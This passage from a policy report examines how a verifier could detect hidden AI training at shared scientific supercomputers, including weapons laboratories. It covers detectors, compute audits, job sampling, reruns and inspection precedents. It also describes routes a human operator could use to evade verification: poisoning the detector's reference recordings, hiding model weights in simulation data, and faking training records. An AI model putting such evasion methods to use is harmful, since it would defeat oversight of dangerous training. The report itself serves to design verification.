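2. Describe each window with 25 numbers, and use them to build an isolation forest. This is a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it gets a higher score.
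3. Make a second recording of declared work on another day, and set a threshold that only 5% of its windows exceed.
4. Monitor the chip, scoring a new window every second, and raise an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold.

The check caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training on the test day, each of which lasted between five seconds and four minutes. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds. The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

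That false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The results for text generation are compatible with rates up to about six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would be too many on a large machine. If each of the 1,456 GPUs in Jean Zay's H100 partition had its own monitor, that rate would produce about 4,000 false alarms a day.

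Kimpson also built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tried them on the new ones, which were made with the same chip and type of probe. The classifier with extra training against disguises mislabelled all of the prompt reading, which is harmless declared work, as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. If classifiers' results can differ this much on a familiar kind of AI work, their results on an unfamiliar simulation deserve little trust.

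An alarm from the declared-work check means only that the chip was doing something undeclared. When Kimpson ran 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, the check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier with examples of similar work raised no alarm. The check's alarm was correct, since the work was undeclared, but the check could not have distinguished a scientist who forgot to declare a new program from someone training a secret model.

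#### Loud and silent failures

The check uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and a second set to choose its threshold. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving some declared work out of one or both sets.

| First set | Second set | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, reading prompts, idle | Generating text, idle | Caught all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
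| Generating text | Generating text | An alarm was already on when 164 of the 188 began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Generating text | Generating text, idle | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms | Silent |

One check failed by raising constant false alarms. Its training data included no idle chips, so it flagged them as suspicious. Such alarms make the check useless, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong.

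In the silent failure, the check had learned only text generation, so it gave very high scores to the idle recording in the second set. These scores raised the threshold until most of the idle windows passed, which let the hidden training pass too. A verifier would have seen few or no alerts and assumed that the operator was complying with the agreement.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the verifier made the recordings, so inspectors need to control what runs during that time. They should also test the finished check by running known training. In the silent case above, the check flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single test would have exposed the failure. A subtler error can leave ordinary training above the threshold but hidden training below it, so the test also has to include work closer to what an operator might hide.

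### A centre with new codes every week

No one has tested the declared-work check at a science centre, but Kimpson's results suggest that a new code would trigger an alarm on its first day and that the alarm would continue until someone recorded the code.

Recording the programs would take a lot of time. Kimpson recorded text generation on four days and found that a short reference built from one day's recording flagged 29% of the same work on other days. GPU jobs on Indiana University's two machines used 645 different programs. If each program needed four 15-minute recordings, an inspector would have to supervise 645 hours of recording, or about 16 working weeks. Ten new programs a week would add ten hours each week. The total could be higher, because MILC's change of group suggests that some programs would need separate recordings for different problem sizes.

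Staff under pressure to stop the alarms might add a few windows of each new code to the second set, or raise the threshold. Either shortcut could replace false alarms with missed undeclared workloads. Even Kimpson's small experiment left little room to raise the threshold, because declared windows scored up to 0.68 and undeclared ones started at 0.66.

Permitted AI training causes a more basic problem. When ordinary training made up 7% of the first set, the check no longer flagged another ordinary training run at all. Kimpson included that training to simulate an operator corrupting the recordings, but honestly declaring permitted training would have the same effect. A centre that trains protein models would have to include that training in its reference, and the check could then accept language model training as well.

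A single reference for the whole centre is therefore unlikely to work. The verifier could instead compare each job only with recordings of the program its owner declared, much as Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud customers. The check would also suit nodes set aside for simulation, where no training is allowed. New programs could run on other nodes, with closer monitoring, until staff had recorded them.

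### Size and purpose

Even with a perfect detector of this kind, a verifier would not know whether training was allowed. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP in five seconds, which is one five-millionth of the Monitored Threshold. Those five seconds could come from a small protein model or from one chip in a banned run. Both would contain forward passes, backward passes and weight updates, and none of the three experiments tested whether such cases can be distinguished. Kimpson's check even flagged a program that carried out every step of training but discarded the updates, so it produced no trained model.

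Detectors could still help a verifier estimate the most training a project could have done, as precision counters can. The verifier would count only the accelerator-hours flagged as training. This would lower the estimate for many projects, but it would be reliable only if the detector missed little training.

Measuring energy would not show how large a computation was either, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could miss on an A100. In the worst case, the hidden computing was 1.16 times the most the chip could do in the declared format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format.

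The limit fell to 5.9% of capacity under the strictest conditions the team considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work. If the same percentage applied to JUPITER, its operator could still complete a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about eight days.

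## Auditing a centre's jobs, with a worked year

Detectors can't show how large a training run is or whether the agreement allows it, so a verifier also has to audit the centre's jobs. Article VII of the MIRI draft lists possible tools: in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, controls built into chips, declarations of what the chips are running, and reruns of declared work. Scher and colleagues leave the procedure to the technical body. A workable audit could go as follows:

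1. The centre registers every accelerator.
2. Each project declares what it will run, through its application and the five questions about training.
3. The verifier adds up the accelerator-hours each project used and checks that the total fits the size of the machine.
4. The verifier matches every job to a declared project and program.
5. It selects cases: projects with enough hours to break a limit, jobs that match no declaration, and a random sample of the rest.
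6. It examines the code and saved weights in each case and, if doubts remain, reruns part of the job.
7. It clears the project or escalates.

Under Article V, the register lists the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and network links, and governments update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, so a centre can't write off good chips as scrap and use them in secret.

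Adding up the hours is part of what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The centre keeps a record of its chips' activity, the verifier checks the record, and the centre then shows that too few hours remain for a violation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a series of increasingly burdensome responses to unclear cases. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause, or impose a partial penalty. The MIRI draft's last resort, a shutdown, could stop hundreds of unrelated projects on a shared machine, so the verifier should first be able to suspend a single project's account.

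### A year at an imaginary centre

A hypothetical centre has 10,000 accelerators, each as fast as an H100. If jobs occupy them 85% of the time, the centre provides 10,000 × 8,760 × 0.85, or about 74 million, accelerator-hours a year. The table shows how many projects could each have completed a run of a given size if all those hours went to training. The last two columns assume that training runs at 56% of the 8-bit peak, the fastest plausible rate.

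| Size of run (FLOP) | Hours at 40% of 16-bit peak | Most projects that could reach it | Hours at 56% of 8-bit peak | Most projects that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7,000 | about 10,600 | 2,500 | about 29,800 |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | 106 | 250,000 | 297 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 10 | 2.5 million | 29 |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 1, using 94% of the hours | 25 million | 2 |

If the limit were 10^26, the verifier could nearly finish the audit by looking at the largest project's bill. At 10^24 the answer depends on how the centre divides its time. Suppose it has 600 projects, with a few large ones and many small ones:

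| Hours used by each project | Projects | Total hours | Could one exceed 10^24? | Could one exceed 10^22? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 700,000 | 30 | 36 million | Yes | Yes |
| 250,000 to 700,000 | 60 | 24 million | Only with very efficient training | Yes |
| 2,500 to 250,000 | 310 | 14.3 million | No | Yes |
| Under 2,500 | 200 | 0.2 million | No | No |

For the Strict Threshold, the verifier can set aside 510 of the 600 projects without looking at any code. Precision counters could then help narrow down the remaining 90 projects. If 60 of them hardly used the chips' low-precision units, those 60 could not have reached 10^24 FLOP, and only 30 would need a close look.

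For the Monitored Threshold, 400 projects stay on the list. Counters also help less, because an H100's ordinary 32-bit units could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 41,000 GPU-hours at full speed. The verifier would have to rely much more on declarations.

These totals could miss a training run spread across several of the 510 smaller projects, which together used 14.5 million hours, enough for 20 runs of 10^24 FLOP at the usual rate. The verifier should therefore add up the hours of projects that share a leader, files or starting weights, including projects at other centres.

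The other gap is the 15% of the year when the accelerators were supposedly idle or under repair. That is 13 million accelerator-hours, enough for 18 more runs. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring active time with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, which would show whether the accelerators were really idle.

### Sampling jobs and chips

Random checks can catch banned training runs that don't show up in the totals. Suppose the centre runs 500,000 jobs a year and the verifier checks a random 5% of them. If time limits split a banned run into 50 jobs, the verifier has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of checking at least one.

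The 92% figure applies only if the log lists every job, nobody can predict which jobs the verifier will choose, and the verifier recognises any banned job it checks. If it recognised each banned job with probability one half, independently of the others, the figure would fall to 72%. But a disguise that works on one job will probably work on the rest. If there were an even chance that the disguise worked on all of them, the figure would be 46%.

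A cheater could also use fewer jobs. The whole machine could complete 10^24 FLOP in 70 hours, or three one-day jobs. A 5% sample of the year's jobs would require 25,000 checks and include at least one of those three only 14% of the time. Sampling by accelerator-hours works better. The verifier picks a random accelerator and a random hour when it was busy, then checks whichever job was running. A run of 700,000 accelerator-hours takes up 0.94% of the year's used hours, so 318 such draws would include it with 95% probability, however many jobs it was split into.

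The number of draws rises to about 890 for the fastest 8-bit training and is about 32,000 for a run of 7,000 hours. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to enforce the Monitored Threshold.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes sampling the chips themselves. Each chip's built-in software would save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. It would also record a hash, a short code that is calculated from the data and changes if anyone alters the data. An inspector who later examined the chip would read the hash and ask the owner for the training record that produced those weights.

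Suppose a run at the imaginary centre has passed 10^24 FLOP and continues for another 10^24 over 30 days. At Shavit's assumed speed, close to the H100's 16-bit peak, this extra training needs about 386 chips, or 3.9% of the machine. Each of these chips has a 95% chance of saving at least one copy in that time. An inspector would need to examine about 62 randomly chosen chips a month, or 750 a year, for a 90% chance of finding the run.

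To save weights at the right times, the chip's software would have to distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit says there is no straightforward way to do this, and concludes that some chips would have to be exempt for now. On a shared supercomputer that runs both simulations and training on the same chips, such an exemption could cover the whole machine. As an alternative, Shavit mentions saving memory and code from all jobs and sorting them later, but that would expose far more of the scientists' work.

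### Examining a project

Suppose the verifier selects a project that declared a protein model of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and used 900,000 hours. At the usual rate, the declared training would have taken 350,000 of those hours. The other 550,000 could have supplied 8 × 10^23 FLOP more, which would take the total over the Strict Threshold. This gap is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove cheating, since the French language model Lucie-7B had a similar one.

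The examiner would first ask for records of tests and failed runs, then read the code and look at samples of the training data. Saved weights show the model's size and how training progressed. They may also show that a team has reported one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run start with random weights from a known generator, so that the verifier can reproduce those weights. Scientific teams often fine-tune existing models, so an agreement would also have to allow a declared starting model.

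If doubts remain, the verifier can rerun part of the training:

1. During the original run, the team regularly saves the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the order of the training data, and sends the verifier a hash of each set of files.
2. The verifier later chooses short segments of the run at random.
3. It loads the weights saved at the start of a segment and repeats the training steps on the same data.
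4. It compares the result with the weights saved at the end. A small difference is normal, but a large one suggests that the files did not come from the declared training.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. If a team fakes a share *s* of its segments and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If a team faked a fifth of its segments, ten checks would catch it 89% of the time. The experiments roughly matched the formula. They also showed why reruns are worthwhile, since none of the statistical detectors could separate honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine training statistics.

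#### Rerunning a simulation

A simulation project can also hide training, so the verifier needs to check simulations too. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning a simulation between two randomly chosen saved states. For a project that screens many possible drugs, the verifier could repeat the analysis on a random sample of those drugs.

The verifier can also use the rerun to estimate how long the declared work should have taken. Suppose a climate project billed 1 million hours for 10 million time steps, and the verifier needs 30 hours to repeat 1,000 steps. The whole simulation should have taken 300,000 hours, which leaves 700,000 unexplained, just enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP. A cheater could try to account for those hours by adding useless calculations to the declared code and claiming to have run them. Baker and colleagues think this would be one of the harder tricks to counter.

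They also list simpler options. A project could move its simulation to ordinary processors that are poorly suited to training, or let the verifier inspect everything if the work isn't sensitive. Full inspection would suit much university science, because the teams intend to publish their methods and results anyway.

### What makes reruns hard

#### Results that differ

Rounding can make two honest runs of the same program differ slightly, because chips may add the same numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chip adds 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The exact answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 gives 0.0020, but an Nvidia L40S gives 0, because small terms can disappear when a chip rounds a total near 65,504. Over a long training run, such differences can produce noticeably different weights.

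Hawkeye reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, if the verifier knows which type of GPU did the work. It matched every result in tests on three generations of Nvidia chips. With exact matches, a verifier would not have to allow for small numerical differences that a cheater could exploit. But training also includes other operations and exchanges between chips, and the tests did not cover AMD or Intel GPUs. An ordinary processor is also so much slower than a GPU that a verifier could check only small samples.

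Chaotic simulations are even more sensitive. A rounding difference in a weather model grows until the original run and the rerun show different storms, so the verifier has to rerun stretches short enough that the difference stays small.

#### Cost

Each of Nguyen and colleagues' spot-checks took under 1.5 seconds, but the verifier also trained a complete reference model to learn what normal training looked like. In total, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model once. If the imaginary centre's 30 close cases were all runs of 10^24 FLOP, checking them this way would take between 42% and 65% of its yearly computing, while rerunning 1% of each run would take 0.3%. Without a reference model, the verifier would have to set the tolerance another way, perhaps by repeating a few segments several times and measuring how much the results varied.

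#### Private data

A rerun needs the original data, which may include patients' records or a company's designs. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides have inspected. The team would load its files there, and the verifier would learn only whether the files passed. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", since each side would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware. The MIRI draft would instead let inspectors review data at the centre under supervision but forbid them to take any away.

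#### False records

A team may also build a false training record that survives the rerun. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attackers did this with less computing than honest training would have needed. Baker and colleagues describe another trick, in which the code appears to train a model but copies in finished weights hidden in the data. The defences they suggest include making teams process their data in a verifiably random order and checking the model for memorisation of its most recent training data. Nobody yet knows which combination of defences would be enough.

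### Who does the audit

The centre's staff are the best people to match jobs to declarations, because they know the programs and can ask a user about a strange job the same day. But they depend on those users' success. A national body could compare records from several centres and compel answers, though other countries may not trust it to report its own government. Foreign inspectors would be more convincing to those countries, but they would know the least about local codes and raise the most concern about secrets.

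A sensible division would give routine matching to the staff and close examinations to the national body. Foreign inspectors would repeat some of the examinations and choose the random samples, because a centre that chose its own sample could avoid the jobs it wanted to hide.

Ansari rates on-site inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring by itself. The workload depends heavily on the threshold. If each random check takes half a day and each close examination takes two working weeks, the imaginary centre's 318 random checks and 30 close examinations would keep about two inspectors busy all year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, stations the same number at each commercial nuclear plant. Closely examining all 400 projects that could have passed the Monitored Threshold would take about 18 inspectors.

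If inspectors find a violation, they have to work out who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported it. A centre should notice a banned run before a foreign inspector does, so a prompt report from the centre suggests that the user acted alone, while silence suggests that the centre was involved. Silence is weaker evidence of involvement when the run is small, because honest staff could easily miss it.

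### When the centre is the suspect

A centre that wants to cheat controls most of the evidence. It can delete a job from the log, charge its hours to a real climate project or report busy accelerators as idle. An auditor who samples the log will never find a deleted job. Cold War export licences dealt with this by barring buyers from changing the operating system that produced the usage logs.

The verifier would need totals that the centre can't edit. It would get these by counting the chips itself and using sealed electricity meters, with cameras to show any tampering. The centre would then have to explain every active hour, and the verifier would rerun a sample of the jobs the centre gave as explanations.

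Staff could also report what they know. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement require centres to send employees regularly to an office secured by the verifier, so that a whistleblower's visit would look like any other.

#### An independent record of traffic

A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), would put a device on every link between a cluster and the outside world. The device would hash all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the centre kept the data. Later, an auditor would pick some of the hashes, and the centre would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would find at least one with 96% probability.

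Each side would normally worry that the other had rigged the device. The design therefore splits the light in the optical fibres, so the centre can see exactly what the verifier receives and both can check that the hashes are correct. The device also rewrites parts of each data packet that could carry hidden messages, and sends packets on a fixed schedule because their timing could also carry messages.

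The proposal is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say it needs testing. It assumes that guards or cameras would stop anyone from carrying a disk out of the building. The device is meant to make it hard to get the finished model out. It can't detect training because it monitors only outside links.

That would be harder at a scientific centre than at the language-model services the design is meant for. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A centre could hide it in the last bit of each 64-bit number in about 9 terabytes of simulation results, a modest amount for a climate project. An exact rerun would expose the altered bits, but a rerun that allowed for rounding differences might not.

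A government could also leave the model on the machine and use it there, because sending out written answers takes far less bandwidth than sending out weights. To catch that, the verifier would also have to monitor traffic inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues note that a single tap recording 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the verifier could keep only random samples.

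## Computers that run classified nuclear weapons simulations

Auditors need a centre's job records, and often its code and data. Governments would refuse to show foreign inspectors any of these for the computers that simulate nuclear weapons, which include some of the fastest in the world.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty held their last known explosive tests between 1990 and 1996, and many of their warheads are now decades old. Plutonium slowly decays, which traps helium in the metal and knocks atoms out of place. The explosives and plastics around it also break down. To judge whether a warhead would still work, scientists simulate the explosion from the first detonation to the nuclear reactions, and check their programs against old test results and smaller experiments.

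| Country | Laboratory | Machine | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Livermore | El Capitan | About 44,500 MI300As; now classified |
| United States | Los Alamos | Venado | 2,560 GH200s; on a classified network since 2025 |
| United States | Los Alamos | Mission | Will run only classified work |
| United States | Los Alamos | Vision | Will run unclassified work |
| France | The military division of the CEA | EXA1 | Its newer part uses GH200s |
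| Britain | AWE, Aldermaston | Vulcan | A Cray ordered in 2019; few details |
| China | China Academy of Engineering Physics | Not known | Almost nothing |
| Russia | Sarov and Snezhinsk | Not known | Very little about current machines |

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) expects Vision to have AI capabilities similar to Mission's. Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Full deployment is due in 2027 and 2028, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American warheads.

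In China, the same supercomputers may serve both weapons scientists and civilian users. In 2015, the US government restricted sales to supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin because it believed weapons scientists used their Tianhe machines. Those centres also serve universities and companies. If an agreement on shared supercomputers let China exclude any computer that does some weapons work, China might exclude the machines the agreement is meant to cover.

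Russia's weapons laboratories have had at least one known case of unauthorised computing. In 2018, the authorities arrested engineers at Sarov for trying to mine bitcoin on a laboratory supercomputer. Security staff reportedly noticed when the engineers connected it to the internet. A training run does not need an internet connection, so staff would not detect one this way.

### AI at the weapons laboratories

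In August 2025, Los Alamos began running OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, which the three American weapons laboratories share. Venado's uses include studying ageing plutonium (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), o3 has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. AI agents that plan and launch simulations also run on Venado, and Nvidia expects them to run on Mission and Vision.

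Livermore has deployed Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore*. But in March 2026, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

NNSA (2026) describes using Venado and El Capitan in the AI-aided design of Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle. El Capitan's planned work at Livermore includes simulations combined with large machine-learning tools, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Deterrence* (2025). Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reports that seven of the Genesis Mission's 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. One plan is to use AI to search the archive of classified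 weapons tests.

The MIRI draft's limits do not apply to running a finished model, but the laboratories also train models. *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026) describes a Los Alamos physicist who is training language models to work on fusion problems. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describe a national security AI platform that would support "large-scale AI training and inference". NNSA has asked companies for ideas on developing AI in classified settings, and says it wants "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering.

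A powerful commercial model already on a classified machine can also be trained further there. At the usual 40% of peak performance, Venado would reach the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on such training in 27 hours.

### What an inspector could learn

The most sensitive items are the codes and their input data. A weapons code contains decades of knowledge about how materials behave in a nuclear explosion, and an input file can give a warhead's dimensions and materials. An inspector who examined a weapons job the way described for a university project would see both.

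The job log is less sensitive but still useful to a rival. A sudden series of very large runs might mean that a laboratory had found a fault in an existing warhead or was working on a new one. Over several years, the log would also show how much computing each weapons programme received.

Network and memory readings could suggest how detailed a simulation is and how many physical quantities it tracks. The grid simulation described earlier held 500 × 500 × 500 cells on each node, with ten 8-byte values per cell, so each node used 10 gigabytes of memory and sent 20 megabytes to each neighbour. Someone who knew only those two totals could divide the first by the second to get 500, the number of cells along each side, and then work out that each cell held ten values. Real programs store other data too, so estimates for them would be rougher.

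Power readings might show when a program moved from one stage of the simulated explosion to the next. Inferring a warhead's shape or materials from them would be much harder, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it. But the laboratories would have to assume that a foreign intelligence service would keep the readings and try again with better methods. The most detailed measurements, such as electrical current sampled millions of times a second, would help both the verifier's classifier and a spy.

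### Why a blanket exclusion would be the largest loophole

The simplest way to protect these secrets is to leave weapons computers out of the agreement. El Capitan could then pass the Strict Threshold in 16 hours, and no outsider could check whether it had. In a year it could do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as some of the largest commercial training runs of 2025.

Future classified machines could be much larger, because the government would decide which computers to classify. Venado spent its first year on open science, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) quotes a director saying that the plan was always to move it to the secure network. A government could also move a site as large as Argonne's planned Solstice to a secure network, and Solstice could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks.

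The American laboratories already work with leading AI companies, so they also have ready access to the people and models a secret project would need. A blanket exclusion for classified computers might require less reporting than even the submarine-fuel exemption in nuclear inspection agreements, which makes a country report how much material it withdraws from inspection.

The MIRI draft does not exclude these machines. Article VII allows different checks at different facilities, so sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, less access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues accept that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone still verify that their machines are not doing dangerous AI work. They leave the method to the technical body and the governments concerned.

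The same article's last resort, switching off chips that cannot pass verification, is much harsher. No nuclear-armed government is likely to switch off its main weapons computer, so the draft needs a working verification method before anyone invokes that rule.

### Six ways to limit or check them

#### Exclude the machines but cap their size

Under a cap, each country could keep a fixed number of unmonitored accelerators. The cap could be low enough that all of them together would need more than a year to reach a chosen FLOP limit.

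| Limit that must take over a year | H100s allowed, at 40% of 16-bit peak | H100s allowed, at 56% of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 28 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 280 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 2,800 |

The last column is safer because it assumes the most efficient plausible training. It also fits the reasoning behind the draft's cut-off for unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at half their 8-bit peak. On the same assumptions, a one-year rule would allow 32 H100s.

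El Capitan's chips are about as fast as H100s, and it has roughly 1,600 times as many as the strictest rule for 10^24 FLOP would allow. Even the loosest rule in the table would allow less than a fifth of its chips. Venado would just fit under the stricter cap for 10^26 FLOP. A cap could therefore allow a small classified cluster, but none of these caps would allow a leading weapons computer.

The cap should apply to a country's total, like the one-tonne limit on nerve agents, because a government could evade a per-machine cap by building many small machines. A cap on the total would reveal only how many chips the country had set aside. The draft tracks AI chips from the factory to the installation site, so the verifier could check new deliveries without entering the laboratory. Chips delivered before the agreement would need a separate count.

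No one would check the computing done within the cap. A laboratory could also continue the same run the next year, so the rule would slow secret training but not prevent it.

#### Limit precision or the links between chips

Blocking number formats less precise than FP32 would reveal nothing about a weapons code. With this block, El Capitan would need more than a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, though only slightly more if training ran at 56% of peak. It would still reach 10^24 FLOP within days.

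A block would also stop the laboratories from using AI inside their simulations and, on Mission, from emulating 64-bit arithmetic.

The MIRI draft also allows limits on the links between chips, which could let a machine run finished models but make large training runs impractical. That would work poorly here because simulations also need fast links, and some training methods let groups of chips work separately for hundreds of training steps before combining their weights. Slow links could therefore hamper the permitted simulations more than a determined cheater's training run. Inspectors would also have to enter the machine room to check the cables, or take the laboratory's word.

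#### Measure only outside the building

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside certain missile factories but could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving the sites. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring data centres from outside in a similar way, by measuring power, heat and network traffic.

An electricity meter would show whether a laboratory had greatly expanded its machine, so it would support a cap well, but it would reveal much less about what the machine was running. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, or about 260 gigawatt-hours a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use roughly 0.5 gigawatt-hours, less than 0.2% of that, and the machine would draw much the same power if it were busy with simulations instead.

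Finer readings might show the pattern of training, although Kimpson and colleagues found that classifiers easily confuse it with other loads. They would also show a rival when the laboratory was busiest. Releasing only monthly totals, after a delay, could still reveal an expansion while hiding when individual runs took place.

#### Let a sealed device answer yes or no

Warhead inspectors have faced a similar problem. A radiation detector can confirm that an object contains plutonium, but its full reading may also reveal details of the design. In 1989, American scientists placed a detector near a cruise missile on a Soviet ship and identified both uranium and plutonium in the warhead.

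The solution is an information barrier, a sealed box containing the detector and a small computer. The computer checks the reading against agreed conditions, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium, and the box shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002. Britain and Norway later built one together and practised on radioactive cobalt, since Britain could not legally give Norway information about a real warhead.

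The host needs to trust that the measuring box won't leak secrets, and the inspector needs to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to show a passing result. One solution is to build several identical boxes from simple parts. The inspector picks some at random to take apart, and the host uses another for the measurement and never lets it leave the site.

For a computer, the box could read the precision counters and report each month whether the low-precision units had done more than a set number of operations. An outsider would learn twelve yes-or-no answers a year. This count would be easier to trust than a classifier, which might fail to recognise some kinds of training without anyone noticing.

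The laboratories use AI themselves, so a cap on low-precision operations would restrict their own work. If the box allowed 10^24 such operations a year, El Capitan could run AI work, including inference, at full scale for only about 16 hours a year. On Mission, emulated 64-bit arithmetic would also use up the allowance. The laboratories could move most of their AI work to an open machine such as Vision, where inspectors could see more, but they could not move work that needs classified data.

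The box would also miss slow training in FP64, because it could not flag the arithmetic that simulations ordinarily use. This gap is tolerable on El Capitan for a limit of 10^26 FLOP but not for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

#### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member country. The host may protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which lets it remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also have inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the concern another way.

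These rules would need changes, since they explicitly let the host cover computers and log them off. At a weapons laboratory, inspectors could count the covered racks, check seals and meters, and read a job log with project names removed. They would then pick jobs at random, and the laboratory could run each job's program on a harmless test problem of the same size. The inspectors could compare the running time and power use with the original records.

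This would reveal the size of the machine and its jobs, and perhaps something about the programs. It would provide better evidence about individual jobs than any outside measurement. But the inspectors could not read the code, so a laboratory might hide training inside a program that also did real simulation, or choose a test problem that matched.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, a host country may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into a site. In that time, the laboratory could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP on El Capitan, copy the weights elsewhere and erase the records, with several days to spare. Inspectors making random visits would therefore have to rely on records that the laboratory could not change, such as readings from sealed meters. There is also little experience with challenge inspections, because no country requested one in the treaty's first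 25 years.

#### Inspect before and after classified periods

New weapons computers often run unclassified research first. El Capitan ran a tsunami warning project before its classified work began, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Inspectors could use such a period to count the chips, record their serial numbers and install seals and meters, without access to weapons codes.

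A later visit is harder, because the laboratory would first have to erase or remove every disk that had held secret data. Inspectors could find extra chips or broken seals, but they could not tell from the erased machine what it had run. Short classified periods would not solve this either, because a team could save its weights on a removed disk and continue in the next period. Inspection mainly helps with a cap, since it gives the verifier a trustworthy starting count.

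### Whether the laboratories would agree

Governments would probably refuse monitoring of these computers, which hold some of their best-protected secrets. A rival's monitoring device might carry hidden software to steal or damage data. US law treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, so even an accidental leak could be a crime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help countries without nuclear weapons make them, which would restrict the use of inspectors from those countries.

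Rival governments have nevertheless accepted close checks on nuclear weapons before. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured the power of underground nuclear tests at each other's test sites. Scher and colleagues point out that under the START I treaty of 1991, the two countries shared almost all the telemetry from missile flight tests and the information needed to read it. The New START treaty of 2010 let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shapes. In each case, negotiators found a measurement that could check compliance without revealing the weapon's whole design.

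None of these agreements let a rival monitor the computers used to design warheads, and no treaty has yet used an information barrier on a real warhead. Cooperation can also stop, as it did when New START inspections paused in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed by the time the treaty expired in February 2026. The precedents make a count of chips, a delayed report of total electricity use or a sealed device seem negotiable, but they offer much less support for the access inspectors would need to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP on El Capitan.

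Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would also judge their own weapons computers. Either could veto stricter checks, and both might prefer weak ones. Scher and colleagues warn that separate rules for sensitive sites could damage the agreement if other countries see them as unfair. A university that had to ask American and Chinese inspectors to approve a protein model could reasonably complain if those two governments kept far larger machines that nobody could check.
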